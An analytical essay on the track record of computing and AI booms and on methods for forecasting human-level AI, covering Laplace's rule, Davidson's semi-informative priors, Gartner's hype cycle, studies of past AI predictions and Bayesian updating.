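|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming and operations research, from 1947 | Best plans for anything from an air force to a national economy | A numerical goal and known coefficients | Standing | Planning in refineries, factories and transport | 5 to the first commercial use, over 40 for very large problems |
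| Company-wide information systems, from 1958 | One system to inform every manager and replace many of them | Managers who knew what information each decision required | Standing, forecasts | Payroll, bookings, stock control, later integrated business software | Under 10 for single tasks, over 30 for integrated software |
| Business computers, from the 1950s | A revolution in productivity | Firms that reorganised their work | Forecasts, until 1995 | Computers in almost every office | A few for payroll, about 40 for a clear effect on productivity |
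| Internet and telecom, 1990s | Explosive growth in traffic and profits | Demand that grew as fast as capacity | Funding | The networks, online shops | About 10 |
| Early symbolic AI, from 1956 | Programs that solve problems in general | Problems small enough to search | Funding, forecasts | Search methods, chess programs | About 40 for champion-level chess |
| Expert systems, from 1980 | Specialists' judgement as software | A narrow, stable subject with rules that people could state | Funding, standing | Business rules, product configuration | About 10 |
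| Machine learning without deep networks, from 1990 | Prediction of almost anything from enough data | Many past cases that resemble future ones | None across the field | Credit scoring, spam filters | Credit scoring was already in use; about 10 for spam filters |
| Deep learning before chatbots, from 2012 | Replacement of radiologists and drivers within 5 to 10 years | Plentiful data and a clear measure of success | Forecasts | Image reading, translation, some driverless taxis | Under 10 for translation; driverless taxis still serve few cities |

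The dates in the last column involve some judgement, because most of these tools became routine for one task long before another.

### Common patterns and differences

Part of each of the eight tools stayed in use, although some products disappeared, including Lisp machines and Google Flu Trends. In every case, at least one of the boldest promises came true late or not at all.

Other patterns hold only in some cases. Spending fell in three of them, and for early symbolic AI the fall mainly affected the large laboratories. Linear programming and expert systems ended up with narrower uses than their promoters had wanted, while the internet and deep learning spread beyond their original uses. Faster machines overcame what had held back large-scale optimisation, integrated business software and computer chess, but they could not predict landlords' behaviour for San Francisco's planners or keep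 XCON's rules up to date.

The cases also differ in who bore the losses. Telecom's lenders and shareholders lost money, while customers got cheap capacity. Operations researchers and systems men mainly lost prestige. The failings of Epic's sepsis alarm mostly affected doctors and patients.

### How the choice of cases decides the odds

In its general form, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next case, after *s* successes in *n* cases, at

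(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose a tool succeeds if it changes the economy about as much as its promoters said it would. Linear programming, company-wide information systems, expert systems and the older machine learning all fell short, so the rule gives the next boom a 1 in 6 chance of success. If all eight cases in the table fell short, the chance is 1 in 10. Counting electricity or the internet as a success changes both figures.

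| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four tools | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| The four tools and electricity | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| The four tools, electricity and the internet | 2 | 6 | 38% |
| All eight, with no successes | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| All eight, with the internet as a success | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| All eight and electricity, with electricity and the internet as successes | 2 | 9 | 27% |

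Each row can reasonably be defended. As with computing, firms had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, but economists chose it for comparison because they already knew it had succeeded. The internet changed shopping and communication, though later than investors had hoped. For a forecast of mass unemployment, both would count as failures because neither put most people out of work, so adding them would lower the odds.

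The forecast depends as much on which event is being predicted as on which cases are counted. Spending fell in three of the eight cases, so the same rule gives a 40 percent chance that it will fall next time. In all eight, a bold promise was met late or not at all, so the rule gives a 90 percent chance that this will happen again. The cases therefore support a forecast of missed deadlines much better than a forecast of a crash.

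Laplace's rule also assumes that every case has the same chance of success and that one outcome does not affect another. The eight cases overlap too much to be treated as independent. Herbert Simon promoted both operations research and symbolic AI, and expert systems grew out of the same laboratories as the early AI programs. Two booms that failed for the same reason are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

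### Davidson's estimate for human-level AI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to the date of human-level AI, defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He wanted a prior, which is a starting probability chosen before considering specific evidence. To find one, he imagined a forecaster who has lived in isolation since 1956 and learns each year only how much AI research took place and that nobody has yet built human-level AI.

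Laplace's rule gives this forecaster a simple answer. If each year is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was

1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%

Davidson thought this figure too high because the rule always puts the chance of success on the first trial at 50 percent. In 1956 it would have put researchers' chance of finishing at 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten. In an online discussion, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he added that the early predictions depend on the length of a trial. If a trial is a day, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success on the first day.

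He therefore let the forecaster choose a lower first-year chance. If it is 1/*X*, then in the simplest version of his method the chance for the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

1 / (*X* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *X* is 2. Davidson preferred values between 100 and 1,000, based on how often a serious research field achieves an ambitious goal and how rarely an invention transforms work and society. With *X* at 300, the chance for 2021 was 1/364, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4 percent.

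Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in researcher-years or in computing power instead of by calendar years. He expected both to grow fast, so each coming year would contain unusually many trials. With middling assumptions, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 rose to 8 percent for researcher-years and 15 percent for computing power. He then combined the three versions, with some weight on human-level AI being impossible. His central estimate was 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100.

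The range is wide because he set the inputs partly by intuition, as he acknowledged. His finding that decades of failure are weak evidence against success soon holds up better. Anyone who put the chance by 2036 much below 5 percent had to believe that, even before research began, human-level AI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

A forecaster who starts out too hopeful can later become too pessimistic. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20 percent chance that human-level AI was impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, with a 1 in 2 chance of success in the first year. Early success was very likely under that rule, so after decades without it she would be over 90 percent sure by 2020 that human-level AI was impossible, and would put the chance of achieving it by 2036 below 2 percent. If she had started with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, she would put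 the chance by 2036 at about 6 percent.

To reach 8 percent, Davidson deliberately ignored everything that AI systems can do. The estimate also falls with time, to about 4 percent if nobody has succeeded by the end of 2028. A forecast made in 2026 can start from this estimate, but it should also take account of what language models have achieved.

### Which booms people remember

People often name a boom only after it has failed. Credit scoring and airline reservation systems spread widely, but they rarely appear in lists of computing booms, because neither collapsed.

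This can greatly distort the odds. Suppose 20 technologies raised high hopes and half of them succeeded. If historians remember nine of the failures as booms but only two of the successes, their list has two successes in 11 cases. Laplace's rule then gives the next technology a 23 percent chance of success, whereas the full record would give it 50 percent.

Histories can also omit failures. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) examined 16 published illustrations of the ups and downs of AI. None of them showed a boom in software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, or in the Semantic Web, a 2001 plan to label web pages so that such programs could reason about them. The illustrations mostly showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, although the Semantic Web attracted much research in that period. Adding it to the eight cases as another failure would lower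 the odds from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11.

In 1996 a researcher on software agents warned that information-based companies that did not invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he co-wrote an article conceding that the assumptions about agents had been too optimistic. Agents have since returned as one of the main uses of language models. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen argue that the earlier disappointment proves nothing about the future, because the surrounding technology has changed and neural networks also disappointed people several times before they succeeded. The disappointment is still useful evidence, though not proof, if the problems that made agents fail in the 1990s remain.

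### The hype cycle

Many companies expect new technologies to follow the hype cycle, a curve that the advisory firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It has five stages:

1. an innovation trigger, when a new technology attracts attention;
2. a peak of inflated expectations;
3. a trough of disillusionment, as projects fail and investment falls;
4. a slope of enlightenment, as users learn what the technology is good for;
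5. a plateau of productivity, when its use becomes routine.

Gartner presents its hype cycle as a way for clients to decide how early to adopt a technology. The curve is the sum of two others. Excitement follows a bell curve, while the technology's maturity follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The sum has a trough only if excitement falls faster than maturity rises, so a technology that improves quickly enough may never have one. Without figures for the height and timing of the two curves, the model cannot predict when a trough will come or how deep it will be.

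In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) studied Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009 on 46 energy technologies. They tested three of these (tidal power, solar cells and a type of coal-gasification plant) against counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and proposed that Gartner base its curve on an explicit mathematical model. Their criticism concerns Gartner's method, and three technologies are too few to estimate how many follow the curve.

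The eight computing cases fit the model unevenly. Optimisation comes closest, with high hopes in the 1960s, disillusionment in the 1970s and routine use later. Machine learning without deep networks had no general trough. The internet's fit depends on what the vertical axis measures, since share prices collapsed while traffic kept growing. Nobody built a total management information system, so it never reached a plateau. No outcome would count against the model if a supporter could say that the system was still in the trough.

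### How optimistic early AI forecasts were

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), also written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser went back to the original sources of many well-known predictions. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that machines able to design still better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

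Other famous examples are weaker evidence. In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he wrote that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained many plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

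In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with six public predictions made before 1980, all of which gave less than 30 years. Enthusiasts were evidently more likely to publish a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such effects make public predictions less than a decade too early.

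Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, profitable expert systems. One collection of forecasts contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers' predictions of human-level AI failed on a large scale once, in the 1950s and 60s, and researchers were more cautious for the next two decades, so it is an overstatement to say that they promised human-level AI in every boom.

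The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the 1960s in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser judged him largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found the report persuasive at the time. Dreyfus is one example of a sceptic who did well by examining how the programs worked, without relying on earlier booms.

### A flawed study of forecast accuracy

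*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasts, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It reported that dates 50 years apart were common, and that about a third of experts' predictions put the date 16 to 25 years ahead. It concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as past predictions that had already failed.

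The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then divided the predictions by type of forecaster:

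| Forecaster | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People who work on human-level AI may be more optimistic because of what they know, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

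AI Impacts identified a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, three of the 10-year predictions had failed, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Short predictions fail more often in this sample only because more of the longer ones had not yet come due. If all predictions look like the failed ones, newer forecasters must have been choosing different time spans from older ones, so the resemblance does not show that they make the same errors.

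The same thing can happen with a list of booms, since promises with short deadlines fail first.

Sotala (2016) accepted Grace's correction but defended the general conclusion that experts forecast AI poorly. Sotala's reasons were that experts still disagreed widely, that many of their past predictions had failed, and that psychologists have found expertise develops best with quick feedback, which nobody gets on a forecast of human-level AI. The disagreement and the lack of feedback are good reasons for uncertainty, but neither shows whether the forecasts are too early or too late.

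### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent errors have often gone in the other direction. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded two surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace ran. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. By Alexander's count in 2023, six of their dates were too early and six were too late. The dates for the history essay and for winning the World Series of Poker were exactly right.

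Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. This time AI reached nine milestones sooner than the researchers had expected, and they had given eight of these less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon. They expected that no program would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although one had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT reached five milestones three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected these to take four to ten years.

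Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. If he is right, some of the first survey's accuracy was luck.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts on 69 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, with no clear bias overall. Most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the results are weak evidence about the period since. But they suggest that a single correction for "hype" would make some forecasts worse.

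As a journalist in 2015, Dylan Matthews criticised people who worried about advanced AI for being distracted by a technology that did not exist. He assumed that if they were right, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, published in 2026, he wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss them. He pointed out that investment in AI infrastructure was on course for $650–700 billion in 2026, above a 2024 forecast of $520 billion. Two forecasters he trusts, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, had also predicted too little revenue for AI companies in 2025.

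Matthews now gives this group's predictions much more weight. He works for a funder in the field, and he chose examples of people who had been right, just as sceptics choose booms that failed. He mentions one related group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong. His examples are also stronger evidence about investment and revenue than about the group's boldest claims, such as 30 percent annual growth, which he still doubts.

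Forecasters who use the details of a question can do better than those who rely only on a simple track record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the site's forecasts clearly beat Laplace's rule. They also beat it on the 56 questions about AI, by a smaller margin. These were mostly short-term questions, but the result is a reason not to rely on the outside view alone.

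### How evidence changes the odds

Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that a boom is real, the figure for eight failures, and then learns something about it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the boom is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Promoters choose what to demonstrate, and they can usually find something impressive that works whether or not the boom is real. If an impressive demonstration is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10 percent.

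Suppose that 10 of every 100 booms are real, and that large revenue is four times as likely in a real boom as in a false one. If 80 percent of the real booms and 20 percent of the false ones earn large revenue, that is 8 real booms and 18 false ones. A boom with large revenue therefore has an 8 in 26 chance of being real, or about 31 percent.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often real and false booms earn large revenue, and eight cases are too few to find out. The table shows the results for other starting points and other strengths of evidence.

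| Starting chance | Evidence twice as likely if real | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 71% | 86% |

Two people who choose different reference classes can remain far apart after seeing the same moderate evidence, but strong evidence brings them closer together.

Signs that depend on one another should not be counted as separate evidence. If investors bid up a company's shares because its revenue has grown, multiplying the odds by four for the revenue and by four again for the share price would raise a probability of 10 percent to 64 percent, even though both signs reflect the same revenue growth.

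Some demonstrations should get a ratio above 1. When outsiders design a test, choose its problems and keep them secret, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its games, a company cannot simply show its best example.

The ratio also depends on what is being forecast. Customers' payments are good evidence that a tool is useful, but they may be weak evidence about whether investors are about to lose money. Telecom companies had large revenue too when their boom peaked, so large revenue may be almost as likely before a crash as when no crash follows.

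### Conditions for a sound "this time is different" argument

The eight cases suggest three conditions that such an argument should meet.

**The feature is new.** Cheaper hardware alone does not count as new, because nearly every earlier boom had it. An old trend can still produce something new by passing a critical level, as data and computing power did for neural networks by 2012. Anyone who argues that this has happened should say what the level is and how they know the technology has passed it.

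The cases differ in whether the new technology removed the cause of earlier failures. In the 1980s DARPA got the faster computers it wanted but not the general expert system, because speed did not supply the knowledge the system lacked. Unit drive, which gave each factory machine its own motor, removed the shafts that had fixed every machine's position.

Results outside demonstrations can support a claim about what computers will do. These include higher output, lower costs, or repeated purchases by customers who are free to stop. The results must concern the claim itself, so a profitable payroll program does not support the claim that computers will make a company's strategic decisions.

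| Argument | Is the feature new? | Does it remove a cause of earlier failures? | Are there results outside demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit drive, about 1900 | Yes | Yes, managers could arrange machines freely | Yes, though mostly engineers' reports of 20 to 30 percent more output |
| Leavitt, 1963: computers can help with almost any decision | Yes | No, managers could not explain how they made decisions | Only for routine work |
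| Telecom, 1998: traffic doubles every 100 days | It was true briefly in 1995 and 1996 | No, companies still built before they had customers | No, traffic was doubling about once a year |
| Language models can do most kinds of written task | Yes | Partly | Yes in revenue and coding, not clearly in national output |

The "partly" for language models covers several causes of failure. These models remove much of the work of adapting a tool to each new problem, but they can't supply facts that nobody recorded or decide what an organisation wants, and people still have to check many of their answers. The argument is therefore strongest for work such as programming and weakest for predicting how a child's life will turn out.

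AI's greater versatility also gives investors little reassurance. It may increase demand, but companies can still build too much, as telecom companies did.

The claim that AI will speed up its own development meets the first condition more clearly than any other, since no earlier tool in the table could do so much of the work of improving itself. A strong enough effect could also remove one cause of past disappointments, which is that researchers needed decades to improve their methods. The results so far come mainly from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can check few of them.

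An argument may fail the third condition only because it is made early. In 2015 nobody could have pointed to large revenue from language models, so the arguments Matthews criticised would have failed it too. The conditions indicate how confident to be that a boom is different, but someone choosing a career or preparing for a disaster may have good reason to act on a 10 percent chance, long before the results are known.
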